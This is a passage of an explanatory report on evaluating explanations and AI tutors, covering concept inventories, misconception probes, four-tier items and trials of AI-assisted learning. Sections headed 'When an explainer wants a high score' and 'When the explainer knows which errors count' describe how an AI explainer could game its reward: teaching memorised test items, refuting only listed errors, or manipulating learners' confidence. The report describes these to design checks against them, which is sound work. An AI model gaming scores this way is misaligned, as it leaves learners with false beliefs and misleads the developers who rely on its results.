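Language models could reduce the work of developing inventories by drafting questions and distractors. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) presents a method that generates distractors using predictions of which options students will choose. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) describes most recent methods as either training a language model on suitable examples or prompting it with instructions, and reports that researchers have seldom validated such methods with data from students. Validation matters because a distractor can look plausible to its author, human or AI, without matching anything that learners believe.

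Some researchers have instead tried out distractors on other language models, assuming that models make the same mistakes as learners. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, give reasons to doubt this. They asked three models each question of the Trento inventory 30 times. When a model was wrong, it usually chose the same wrong option each time, while students' wrong answers were spread over several options. About 84% of students answered one question correctly, but GPT-5.2 got it wrong all 30 times because it misinterpreted the drawing.

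One of the models also got a question wrong because of a single word. The English translation used "comoving", which has a special meaning in Einstein's relativity, and GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of attempts, though 87% of students had answered the original Italian version correctly. When the researchers changed the word to "attached", GPT-5.2 was right 80% of the time. The other two models answered correctly every time with either word. Trying out questions on a language model might therefore help to find ambiguous wording, but it can't show which wrong answers people will choose. An earlier study, which Tufino and colleagues cite, found that a chatbot's wrong answers often resembled common student misconceptions, but as models improve, they make fewer mistakes of any kind to study.

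It would be safer to have a model draft distractors from transcripts of interviews with learners and then test the drafts on other learners. It would also help to use a different model from the one that writes the explanation. If one model did both, the same physics mistake could appear in both the explanation and the answer key, and learners who picked it up would score well.

### When an explainer wants a high score

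An explainer could easily teach to the FCI, because the test has few questions, they are fixed, and the 1992 article included a full copy. Hestenes and colleagues warned that students could memorise the answers, which would defeat the purpose of testing their reasoning. By 1998 some institutions were giving students the answers, and Hake feared that the test might remain useful for only another year.

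Teachers have tried to keep students from seeing the FCI in advance. The website PhysPort lets only verified educators download it and similar tests. Madsen and colleagues advise instructors to collect every copy and to call the test something like "mechanics survey", so that students won't look it up. They also recommend giving credit for taking part but not for correct answers. In one study of another physics inventory, students who scored at least 90% could replace their lowest quiz grade. With this incentive, far fewer students took the test, and those who did scored much higher. Some may have prepared, or perhaps only the best students bothered to take it.

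Hake considered whether teaching to the test could explain the interactive courses' gains. Every instructor who filled in a questionnaire said they had avoided it, but the questionnaires covered only 22 of the 48 interactive courses, and few teachers would admit to it. Hake's better argument was that even the best course had a gain of only 0.69, lower than one would expect if students had known the answers. This argument would not rule out teaching to the test by an AI explainer, which might reveal only some of the answers.

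Several checks could help to detect leaks:

- **Unusual patterns of answers.** Hestenes and colleagues suggest looking for questions on which a whole class chooses the same wrong option. This can expose a teacher who passes on mistakes, but not an explainer that leaks only correct answers.
- **A second test.** Hake looked for students whose FCI scores did not fit their other grades. Similarly, if an explainer raises FCI scores but not scores on a different mechanics test, it has probably taught the questions.
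- **A delay.** Halloun and Hestenes found that gains from memorised answers fade quickly, probably because the distractors still seem right to students who do not understand the physics. Researchers could therefore repeat the test some weeks later.

An AI explainer may have been trained on the inventory's questions. According to *AI and the FCI* (2023), ChatGPT answered roughly 60 to 65% of the FCI correctly in early 2023, and GPT-4 later exceeded 80%. *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025) extended such tests to 54 physics inventories in 35 languages, using GPT-4o. Tufino and colleagues point out that the questions and answers of older inventories are online and have probably become part of models' training data. High scores on them could therefore reflect memorization as well as knowledge of physics.

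Tufino and colleagues chose the Trento inventory because it was not online in any form when they tested the models, in December 2025 and January 2026. Gemini 3 Flash answered 97% of the questions correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for students. GPT-5.2 reached 85–86% with its reasoning mode on. Companies have since released stronger models, but even the models in this study could do well without having seen the test.

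An explainer that knows the FCI's questions can more easily teach to the test. A model trained to raise FCI scores could use questions it has memorised as worked examples, even if its developers never gave it the test, and learners would then recognise them in the post-test. Researchers can reduce this risk by using an unpublished inventory, or by drawing questions from a large pool, as Hake proposed in 1998. Keeping the questions secret works less well if developers use the same 30 through many rounds of training, because the model can adapt to them without seeing them.

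Learners who take the post-test at home can also bypass the explanation by photographing each question and asking a chatbot for the answer. Their scores will then partly measure the chatbot's knowledge of physics. Madsen and colleagues recommended in 2014 that students take inventories in class or at a supervised testing centre, mainly to stop them looking up or sharing the questions. Studies of AI explanations need the same precaution, particularly when they recruit participants online.

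## Misconception probes: the Sydney physics videos

Each wrong option in the Force Concept Inventory matches a false belief that learners hold, but the usual score counts all wrong answers alike. A class's score can stay the same while many students go from having no idea to being sure of something false. A researcher using a misconception probe also records which false belief a learner's answer points to.

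Derek Muller, who later founded the YouTube science channel Veritasium, used questions of this kind at the University of Sydney to study why clear, correct videos often fail to change what students believe. *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations*, by Muller and Sharma, describes an imaginary first-year student who reads about a book sliding down a rough ramp at constant speed. She answers that the force pulling the book down the ramp must be greater than friction, since otherwise it wouldn't move, and rates her confidence at five out of seven. The two forces are equal, because the speed is not changing. She then watches a seven-minute video in which the presenter pushes a book across a table at constant speed and explains that the push and the friction are equal. Afterwards she gives the same wrong answer and raises her confidence to six. Muller and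 Sharma, who had tested more than a thousand students over three years, say this scenario is common.

### Four versions of a video

*Saying the wrong thing* (Muller, Bewes and colleagues, 2008) compared four videos on Newton's first and second laws. All four contained the same correct physics and used the same three examples: a pushed book, a juggling ball, and a toy car on a ramp.

| Version | Length (min:s) | How it treats a ball in the air |
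|---|---|---|
| Exposition | 7:02 | A lecturer explains that gravity is the only force on the ball, ignoring air resistance |
| Extended exposition | 11:22 | The lecturer adds interesting extras, such as why beginners juggle with scarves |
| Refutation | 9:33 | The lecturer adds that people often imagine a force from the hand that stays in the ball and fades, and explains why there is none |
| Dialogue | 11:22 | A student voices that belief, and a tutor's questions expose the problem with it |

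First-year physics students took part online, in their own time, for a mark towards an assignment. They answered 26 multiple-choice questions, watched a randomly assigned video and answered the same questions again. Most of the questions came from another mechanics inventory, the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, and three came from the FCI. Every video directly stated the answers to 12 of the 26 questions, and the other 14 required students to apply the physics to new situations.

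| Version | Students | Median score before | Median score after | Average gain in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposition | 91 | 8.0 | 9 | 1.77 |
| Extended exposition | 95 | 8.0 | 12 | 2.41 |
| Refutation | 86 | 7.5 | 14 | 4.41 |
| Dialogue | 92 | 8.5 | 16 | 4.77 |

The average gain is a better guide here than the change in the median score, which could be much larger because students' abilities varied so widely. Compared with the plain exposition, the effect size was 0.79 for the refutation and 0.83 for the dialogue. These effect sizes are calculated by dividing by the spread of students' gains, which was narrower than the spread of their scores, so they are larger than they would be on the scale used in the Harvard experiment.

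Extra time doesn't explain the result, because the extended exposition was exactly as long as the dialogue and did not reliably beat the short exposition. Discussing misconceptions also didn't hurt students who probably had few of them. In the stream for the strongest students, those who watched the refutation or dialogue gained slightly more than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. But the short videos had a limited effect, and across all four versions the median student in the beginners' stream scored only 23% afterwards.

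The experiment has some weaknesses. Nobody supervised the students, who could have asked friends or looked things up. The researchers excluded 314 of the 678 participants, mostly for not finishing the second test, watching more than one video or rushing. Many of those excluded dropped out after random assignment, so the remaining groups may have differed in motivation. An earlier experiment during a lecture found a similar effect. In *Conceptual change through vicarious learning in an authentic physics setting* (2007), Muller, Sharma and colleagues showed second-year students a video on quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb over. Students who saw a dialogue version scored 0.71 standard deviations higher than those who saw a plain explanation.

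### Why a clear explanation can leave a false belief in place

Students in the four-video experiment also rated their confidence in their answers. Muller and Sharma report that confidence rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale whichever video students watched, although those who saw the refutation or dialogue learned about twice as much as the others. Confidence ratings alone would not have shown which videos taught more.

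*Raising cognitive load with linear multimedia to promote conceptual change* (Muller, Sharma and Reimann, 2008) found that students who watched the dialogue reported more mental effort than those who watched the lecture, and scored higher. Interviews suggested that hearing the misconceptions made students work more actively to understand the material.

Muller and Sharma suggest that a misconception first makes students feel they already know the material. The student with the sliding book hears familiar words about a familiar situation, assumes the presenter is saying what she already thinks, and pays little attention to the details. Some students reported afterwards that the video had presented their own wrong ideas. A push does have to exceed friction to get a book moving, and students who remembered this also applied it to a book already moving at constant speed.

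Muller and Sharma's other explanation is interference from older memories. Muller had moved from Canada to Australia, where some car controls are on the opposite side, and kept turning on the windscreen wipers instead of the indicator. Similarly, a student may follow the correct account of forces during the video but fall back on the older idea when answering a question. The effort ratings and interviews support the explanation that students have a false sense of knowing. The evidence for interference comes mainly from memory research on other tasks. Students took the second test straight after the video, so these experiments can't show what happened later.

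A refutation makes the conflict hard to miss because students hear their own belief, hear that it is wrong, and have to compare two accounts of the ball's motion. They also learn why the belief is wrong. In the juggling example, the lecturer explains that people are confusing the ball's velocity with a force. Some theories of learning predicted the opposite result, because extra material can overload people and the student in the dialogue states false ideas with no warning that they are false. Muller and colleagues cite evidence of this second risk in written refutations, where some readers found support for their misconceptions in texts that did not reject them directly enough.

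### A video that teaches the misconception

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested what happens when the explanation itself is wrong. They were concerned about videos like one from a popular German channel that tells viewers a car "has got a lot of force", as though a moving object stored force inside it. By June 2021 the video had nearly 600,000 views, 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes.

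The researchers made two videos of just over two minutes with the same narrator, visuals and golf-ball example. One correctly explained that a force changes an object's motion and that friction stops the ball. The other taught that a moving object contains force and that the ball stops when its force runs out. They randomly assigned the videos to 149 trainee primary-school teachers in Germany, most of whom had studied little physics.

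Each of the nine test questions had four options, two correct and two matching a misconception. Learners could choose some of each kind, and Kulgemeyer and Wittwer scored the two kinds separately.

| | Misleading video, before → after | Correct video, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Score for correct ideas | 48% → 50% | 45% → 63% |
| Score for misconceptions | 34% → 65% | 33% → 35% |

If the researchers had counted only correct ideas, the misleading video would have looked useless but harmless. The misconception score shows that it did harm. The correct video taught correct ideas without reducing the false ones, which is a less obvious problem and fits the Sydney results.

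Both groups were about equally convinced that their video was correct and that they had understood it. On a scale from 1 (total agreement) to 5, they averaged 1.66 after the misleading video and 1.71 after the correct one. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the misleading video to be more convincing because it fits everyday experience, but they found no reliable difference. The experiment may overstate how much the learners came to believe. The questions closely followed the scripts, so some learners may have repeated what they had just heard, and people in a university study have reason to trust the material.

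### Tasks after the video

Giving learners a task after a video might reduce this confidence. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* reports two experiments with a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy. In one, 88 students spent up to 30 minutes applying the video's ideas to new cases, such as a car driving uphill, while 96 only watched the video. On this study's scale, where 5 is the strongest belief, the first group's belief that they had understood fell from 3.60 to 3.30 after the task. They scored 49% on the knowledge test, no better than the students who had only watched, who scored 50%.

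The second experiment compared an application task of this kind with one that asked students to repeat what the video had said. Belief fell from 3.57 to 3.21 with the application task and from 3.70 to 3.53 with the repetition task. The lower ratings were probably more realistic, given how little the students knew, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the researchers changed some of the statements between ratings. For example, they replaced a statement about whether the video was easy to understand with one about whether the task was. There is little evidence on lasting effects, because only 48 students across the second experiment's three groups completed the follow-up a month later.

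These tasks reduced students' confidence without teaching them more. Researchers can't tell from overall ratings whether students became less confident in the answers they got wrong, so they have to ask about confidence on each question.

### Scoring the answer, the reason and the confidence

A two-tier item asks for an answer and then for the reason behind it, a format that the science educator David Treagust developed in the 1980s. A four-tier item also asks how confident the learner is in each. For the refrigerator, it might look like this:

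1. If someone leaves the refrigerator door open all day in a closed kitchen, does the kitchen get cooler, stay the same or get warmer?
2. How sure are you of that answer?
3. Why does this happen?
   - The refrigerator makes cold, which spreads into the room.
   - The heat it takes in at the front comes out at the back, so the two cancel exactly.
   - The heat it takes in comes out again, together with the energy from the plug.
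   - The motor gives off heat, but an open refrigerator takes none in.
4. How sure are you of that reason?

Learners get credit only if both the answer and the reason are right. Someone who says that the kitchen gets warmer because an open refrigerator takes in no heat would get credit on an ordinary test but not on this one. Requiring both parts also lowers a random guesser's chance of getting credit from one in three to one in twelve.

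Researchers then combine correctness with confidence, counting learners as confident only if they are sure of both parts:

| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and reason both right | Knowledge | Lucky guess |
| Answer or reason wrong | Firmly held misconception | Lack of knowledge |

The labels are convenient but rough. A "lucky guess" may come from a learner who understands but is unsure of themselves, and a confident wrong answer may come from misreading the question. The evidence for a misconception is stronger if the answer and reason fit together, as "cooler" and "the refrigerator makes cold" do, and if the learner gives matching answers to other questions about the same belief. The results also depend on the cutoff between confident and not confident, so it is best to set the cutoff before seeing the data.

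### One hundred learners

Suppose 100 people answer this item before and after reading an explanation of refrigerators:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 20 | 50 |
| Lucky guess | 20 | 5 |
| Lack of knowledge | 45 | 10 |
| Firmly held misconception | 15 | 35 |
| **Total right** | **40** | **55** |
| **Total confident** | **35** | **85** |

Accuracy rose from 40% to 55%, a normalized gain of 0.25, so an ordinary test would show a modest success. But the number of people who were confidently wrong more than doubled. This could happen if the explanation described the pipes correctly but began by saying that a refrigerator "fills the cabinet with cold". Most readers might follow the account of the pipes, but some who had no firm opinion before might remember only the opening.

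Confidence also remained a poor guide to who was right: 20 of the 35 confident people (57%) were right before the explanation, and 50 of 85 (59%) were right afterwards.

Whether the explanation did more good than harm depends on how much harm a confident error does. After the explanation, 30 more people had the knowledge and 20 more had a firm misconception. If we ignore the unsure learners, it did net good only if each new misconception did less than 1.5 times as much harm as the good done by each person's new knowledge. That is probably true for a question about refrigerators. For a question about whether two medicines are safe together, a confident error could be many times worse, because someone who is sure may be less likely to ask a pharmacist than someone who is unsure.

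### Probes for AI explanations

To test a chatbot this way, researchers could compare its explanation with a textbook page, keep the rest of Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's design, and report the number of both firm misconceptions and right answers. They should also record how each person's answers change, because it matters whether people who became confidently wrong were unsure before or had understood.

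The same approach would work for the circuit-board heatmap described earlier. Asking readers what the yellow patch means, why they think so, and how confident they are would show how many had understood the explanation's warning about the patch.

Unlike a video, a chatbot can also ask learners what they believe and then refute that belief. The Sydney students benefited without this tailoring. If a chatbot asks probe questions while teaching, researchers need different questions for the post-test, because learners may otherwise answer by remembering the chatbot's corrections.

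Probes can only detect the false beliefs that their writers thought of. Interviews with learners reveal common misconceptions, but a chatbot might make a mistake that no learner has made, and a learner who picks it up would find no matching option. Researchers can reduce this problem by letting learners write in their own reason, and by interviewing some of them both before and after they read the AI's explanation.

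### When the explainer knows which errors count

Rewarding an explainer for reducing the misconceptions on a list encourages it to refute them. This is partly what we want, because refutation works, but the reward doesn't encourage it to address any others. For example, it might tell learners that a refrigerator doesn't make cold and that an open one warms the kitchen, but never explain where the energy from the plug goes. The learners would do well on the open-door question but might still believe that a refrigerator in a sealed room gives out no more heat than it takes from the food.

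The Sydney refutation and dialogue videos dealt with the most common misconceptions about Newton's laws, the same ones that mechanics inventories target. Muller and colleagues report only the total for all 26 questions, so it is unclear how much students improved on the 14 that went beyond what the videos stated.

An explainer could also teach learners to reject any answer that feels obvious, which would raise their scores because a probe's wrong answers are designed to be intuitive. To catch this, testers can include questions whose intuitive answer is right, such as whether a window air conditioner cools a room. It does, because its hot pipes are outside. A learner who understands the refrigerator can explain why the air conditioner is different, while one who has learned only to reject obvious answers will probably say that the air conditioner warms the room.

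Adding confidence to the score creates further ways to cheat. Suppose developers reward an explainer for the number of people in the knowledge cell. In the example above, 20 people were right but unsure before the explanation. If the explainer merely made everyone confident, the number in the knowledge cell would rise from 20 to 40 with no learning, and the number of firm misconceptions would rise from 15 to 60. If developers only penalise firm misconceptions, the explainer can do well by making everyone doubt themselves. The 15 people with a misconception would then count as lacking knowledge, though they would still believe the same thing. Developers would have to reward knowledge and penalise misconceptions together to rule out these two shortcuts, and the explainer could still ignore unlisted errors.

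The best protection against that is to keep some misconceptions off the list. Researchers who find ten common false beliefs about refrigerators could use five to train the explainer and save the other five for the final test. If learners improve only on the first five, the explainer has probably taught corrections to particular errors instead of how a refrigerator works. The held-back beliefs need to differ in substance from the listed ones, because the same correction would also fix a reworded version of a listed belief.

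## Transfer tests: school mathematics and programming after AI help

A question about a window air conditioner is a small transfer test if the explanation covered only refrigerators. Researchers have run larger transfer tests on people who had AI help with mathematics or programming, and found both harm and benefit.

### How far knowledge has to travel

Psychologists have argued for about a century over how readily people apply what they learn to new situations. In 2002 Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci suggested that much of the dispute arose because researchers used "far transfer" for very different things. They proposed describing each test on nine dimensions. Three concern what transfers: whether the learner acquired a fixed procedure or a general principle, whether the test measures speed, accuracy or choice of approach, and whether the learner has to recall the relevant idea unprompted.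 The other six concern the context:

| Dimension | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an air conditioner works | How sweating cools the body |
| Place | The room where the learner read the explanation | A friend's kitchen |
| Time | Minutes later | A year later |
| Purpose | Another quiz | Deciding where to put a new refrigerator |
| Company | Alone, as before | With other people |
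| Form | Another written question | A repair |

A test can be far on one dimension and near on another. A quiz about sweating given minutes after the refrigerator explanation is far in subject but near in time.

In 1999, John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz objected to the way researchers test transfer. In most transfer tests, people face a new problem without books, colleagues or a chance to try something and revise it. Bransford and Schwartz called this "sequestered problem solving" and thought it hid much of what people had gained from their education. They described an exercise in which fifth-graders and college students planned how to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups' plans were poor, but the college students were better placed to learn. When asked what they would need to find out, they asked about the ecosystems that eagles depend on, while the children asked things like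 what eagles eat.

Bransford and Schwartz therefore proposed testing preparation for future learning. For example, researchers could give two groups different explanations of refrigerators, then have everyone read the same page about heat pumps and take a test on them. If one group learns more from the page, its explanation was better preparation, even if both groups would have failed the test without the page. This method is closer to ordinary life, where people can usually look things up. But it takes longer, and the result depends partly on which page the researchers choose.

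### Scores with the AI still there

When an AI gives the explanations, it also matters whether learners can still use it during the test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) applies an old distinction from psychology between performance, which is what people can do during practice, and learning, which is the change that lasts after a delay and in new conditions. A pupil who does homework with a chatbot open may perform very well without learning anything.

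Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used logic puzzles to compare people's speed when help was available with their later speed without it. They had 124 US adults put six objects in order using five clues, first unaided, then for 20 minutes in which some could give up a fraction of a point to see where one object belonged, and then unaided again. The researchers predicted people's final speed from their speed in the middle stage. The predictions were too high by 0.22 correctly placed objects per minute, on an average of 3.42, for people who had asked for help, and too low by 0.15 for those who had not.

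People chose whether to ask for help, so this comparison doesn't show that the help limited their improvement. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives weak evidence that it did. Speed rose by 1.95 objects per minute in the group without AI and by 1.32 in the group with the cheapest help, but the difference was significant only under a lenient statistical test.

### Mathematics practice in a Turkish high school

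*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which the journal PNAS published in 2025, reports a much larger experiment. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam without laptops. The researchers assigned about 50 classes to three kinds of practice:

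- **Control:** pupils used their textbook and notes.
- **GPT Base:** pupils also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.
- **GPT Tutor:** pupils had the same model, but with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also supplied the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the control group's average scores and the adjusted differences from them:

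| | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and did not reliably change exam scores. The 17% drop is a loss of about five marks out of 100, an effect size of roughly 0.2. This estimate adjusts for pupils' earlier grades and for differences between teachers and graders. The simpler, preregistered comparison gave a loss of 3.5 marks.

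The exam tested near transfer, since each problem closely resembled a practice problem and pupils sat the exam in the same session. GPT Base therefore left pupils worse at the kind of problem it had just helped them with.

Pupils who practised with GPT Base may have done worse on the exam because they copied its answers. In the chat logs, they most often pasted in the question or asked for the answer, while pupils with GPT Tutor increasingly offered attempts of their own. Practice scores also counted towards grades, which gave pupils a reason to copy. Another possible cause is the chatbot's mistakes. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. If those mistakes had lowered exam scores, pupils should have lost most on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base often solved by a wrong method. The researchers found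 no reliable sign of this. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. If copying was the problem, though, greater accuracy would raise practice scores without protecting exam scores.

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor both had the solutions and withheld them, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. GPT Tutor's failure to beat the textbook also doesn't mean that no AI tutor could. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, as saying that they had tested one tool "with fairly simple prompt engineering".

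After each exam, pupils also rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. The GPT Base group's ratings were no lower than the control group's. The GPT Tutor group rated their exam performance higher than the control group rated theirs, though they had done no better. A survey alone would have missed the harm from GPT Base and wrongly suggested that GPT Tutor improved exam performance.

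Practice scores would have been misleading too, because students who practiced with GPT Base scored higher than those who used the textbook. Developers who use test scores as a training reward for AI tutors therefore need scores from tests that learners take without the tutor.

### Programming with an unfamiliar library

Adults learning at work may behave differently from pupils who want a grade. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. All had instructions and could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

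According to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, about 15 percentage points rather than 17, and an effect size of 0.74. The loss here is in percentage points and is about three times as large as in the Turkish study, though both are often summarized as a 17% loss. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

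The quiz had three types of question:

- **Conceptual questions** asked how the library works, such as what happens when one of several running tasks fails.
- **Code-reading questions** asked what a piece of code would do.
- **Debugging questions** asked what was wrong with a piece of code.

Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of the test because people would lose marks for small slips they could easily fix by looking something up. The groups differed most on debugging and least on code reading. During the task, programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them by themselves, so they had practised debugging. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison in advance.

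They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
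| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

This table is a weak basis for advice because the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of using the assistant. Programmers who ask about concepts may be more curious or already know more. Even the seven who asked only about concepts scored about the same as the average programmer without AI. The table therefore suggests that some ways of using an assistant do little harm, but it offers almost no evidence that any of them improves learning.

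Unlike the Turkish pupils, these programmers seem to have noticed the difference. The group without AI rated its own learning higher, and some in the AI group wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

Shen and Tamkin chose these types of question because, they argue, people who supervise AI-written code have to understand it well enough to find its errors. That is a good reason to test debugging, though a critic could object that programmers will nearly always have an AI at work, so a quiz without one tests a skill they no longer need. The quiz also doesn't show how well people supervise an AI in practice. Researchers could test supervision more directly by giving both groups an assistant and some faulty AI-written code to check. They could also follow Bransford and Schwartz and measure how quickly each group learns another part of Trio.

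Preventing participants from using AI during a test takes effort. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter instructions only reduced this to about 25%. The researchers then switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings for AI use. Without such checks, a study could find no difference between the groups because both had used AI.

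### Tutors that hold back the answer

Other trials have found that AI tutors help. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports that Harvard physics students learned more in less time with a specially designed AI tutor than in an active class. This was a demanding comparison, because the earlier Harvard study had found that active classes beat lectures. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) points out that the students using the tutor were highly motivated and the tool was well designed.

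*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When pupils got the first question in a unit wrong, some received a prewritten hint about their mistake, and others chatted with a tutor. Each chat session was randomly assigned either a human tutor or LearnLM, an AI model that Google had adapted for teaching. Human tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted and could edit it before the pupil saw it.

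| Pupils who succeeded | After a hint | After a human tutor | After LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| On that question or a follow-up on the same topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| On the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The measured benefit of tutoring depended heavily on the distance of transfer. Human tutors beat hints by 26 percentage points on the original question but by only 4.5 on the next topic. A study that tested only the original question would have greatly overstated how much tutoring helped. It would also have found almost no difference between LearnLM and the human tutors, because nearly everyone succeeded with either.

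On the next topic, students tutored by LearnLM scored 5.5 points higher than those tutored by humans. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so LearnLM could have been slightly worse. The evidence for its ten-point advantage over hints is much stronger.

Several features of the UK trial may explain why it turned out better than the Turkish one. Pupils received help only after they had tried a question, so they could not begin by asking for the answer. LearnLM had instructions to guide them with questions, and the platform gave it the misconception that their wrong answer suggested. Human supervisors sent 74.4% of its messages unchanged. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because LearnLM could keep asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. Because of this supervision, the trial provides little evidence of how LearnLM would perform alone.

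The tests and comparison groups differed as well. The Turkish researchers compared a chatbot with a textbook and set a written exam on the topic pupils had just practised. The UK researchers compared a supervised AI with a human tutor or a hint and used one multiple-choice question on a topic that built on the previous one. We can't subtract one result from the other to find out how much the tutor's design matters.

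### A semester at the University of Maryland

All these tests came soon after the AI help, so they don't measure changes later in a course. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a semester-long trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The researchers randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer students an AI tutor that drew on the course materials. Among sections of the same course, those with the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, and participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

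A quiz after each tutoring session would have measured only what students learned in that session. It could not have shown that they were skipping other parts of the course, or whether students who never opened the tutor were harmed.

But there are good reasons to doubt that the tutor caused these losses. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of students offered the tutor ever used it, and about 40% of those used it for a single session. If the tutor harmed only its users, and the same share used it in the same-course sections, users would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average (0.37/0.15), which is not believable for a tool most of them barely used.

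The tutor could have affected other students indirectly, perhaps by changing how instructors taught. With only 30 instructors, random assignment can also easily leave differences between groups, so those who received the tutor may have graded more strictly or set fewer online activities. Final grades also often include marks for handing work in, so lower participation could reduce a grade without any loss of knowledge.

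The word "tutor" also overstates what the tool did. According to Bartanen, only two instructors ended the term with it in the mode that guides students towards an answer, and the rest had it answer directly. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, another version of the paper by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports that 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions and under 1% sought feedback on a student's own work. Across all courses, it estimates a loss of 0.29 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The trial is a good reason to measure outcomes beyond the session itself, but it is weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades.

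### Weeks and months later

A delay can change the result in either direction. Effort that slows people down during practice often helps them remember, a pattern psychologists call desirable difficulty. An explainer that removes this effort may therefore look better in a test on the same day than in one a month later. Fan describes one trial in which an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. In another, people who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied traditionally.

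Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school pupils over 30 months. After pupils began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished faster, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell. The fall was small in the first month and grew to about 20% within six months. In the entrance exams for high school and college, the full loss appeared after about two years. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

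This study was observational. Pupils decided when to start using AI and later reported the date in a survey. If some turned to it because they were already losing interest in school, the estimated effect of AI would include a decline that would have happened anyway. The estimated loss in monthly exams, 1.4 standard deviations, is also far larger than in the randomized trials above. The researchers explain that averaging each pupil's scores across subjects shrinks the standard deviation, and that the loss is about half as large on the more common scale.

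Randomized trials can also run for longer. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach pupils rather than give them answers. Khanmigo raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. This effect is much smaller than most in this section, but it reflects ordinary school use and includes pupils who rarely took part. Researchers can also look at grades in follow-on courses, as economists have done to evaluate teachers.

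### How many learners a trial needs

An effect as small as Khanmigo's is hard to detect. When researchers compare two groups of n learners each, chance alone makes the difference between their averages vary by about √(2/n) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times this large. Rearranging gives a useful rule:

learners per group ≈ 16 / (effect size)²

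| Effect size | Where it comes from | Learners per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Programmers' quiz scores | 30 |
| 0.20 | Turkish pupils' exam scores | 400 |
| 0.07 | Khanmigo over a school year | 3,300 |

Shen and Tamkin had only 26 programmers per group. They planned for an effect size of 0.85, half of what they had seen in a small pilot. In a study this small, the estimated effect must be about 0.56 or larger to be statistically significant, so small studies that report a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. The 95% interval around their result runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. AI probably reduced what these programmers learned, but the true loss could be much smaller than the reported estimate. Small samples are common in this field. Fan cites a review of 56 studies of AI and learning in which only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum standards.

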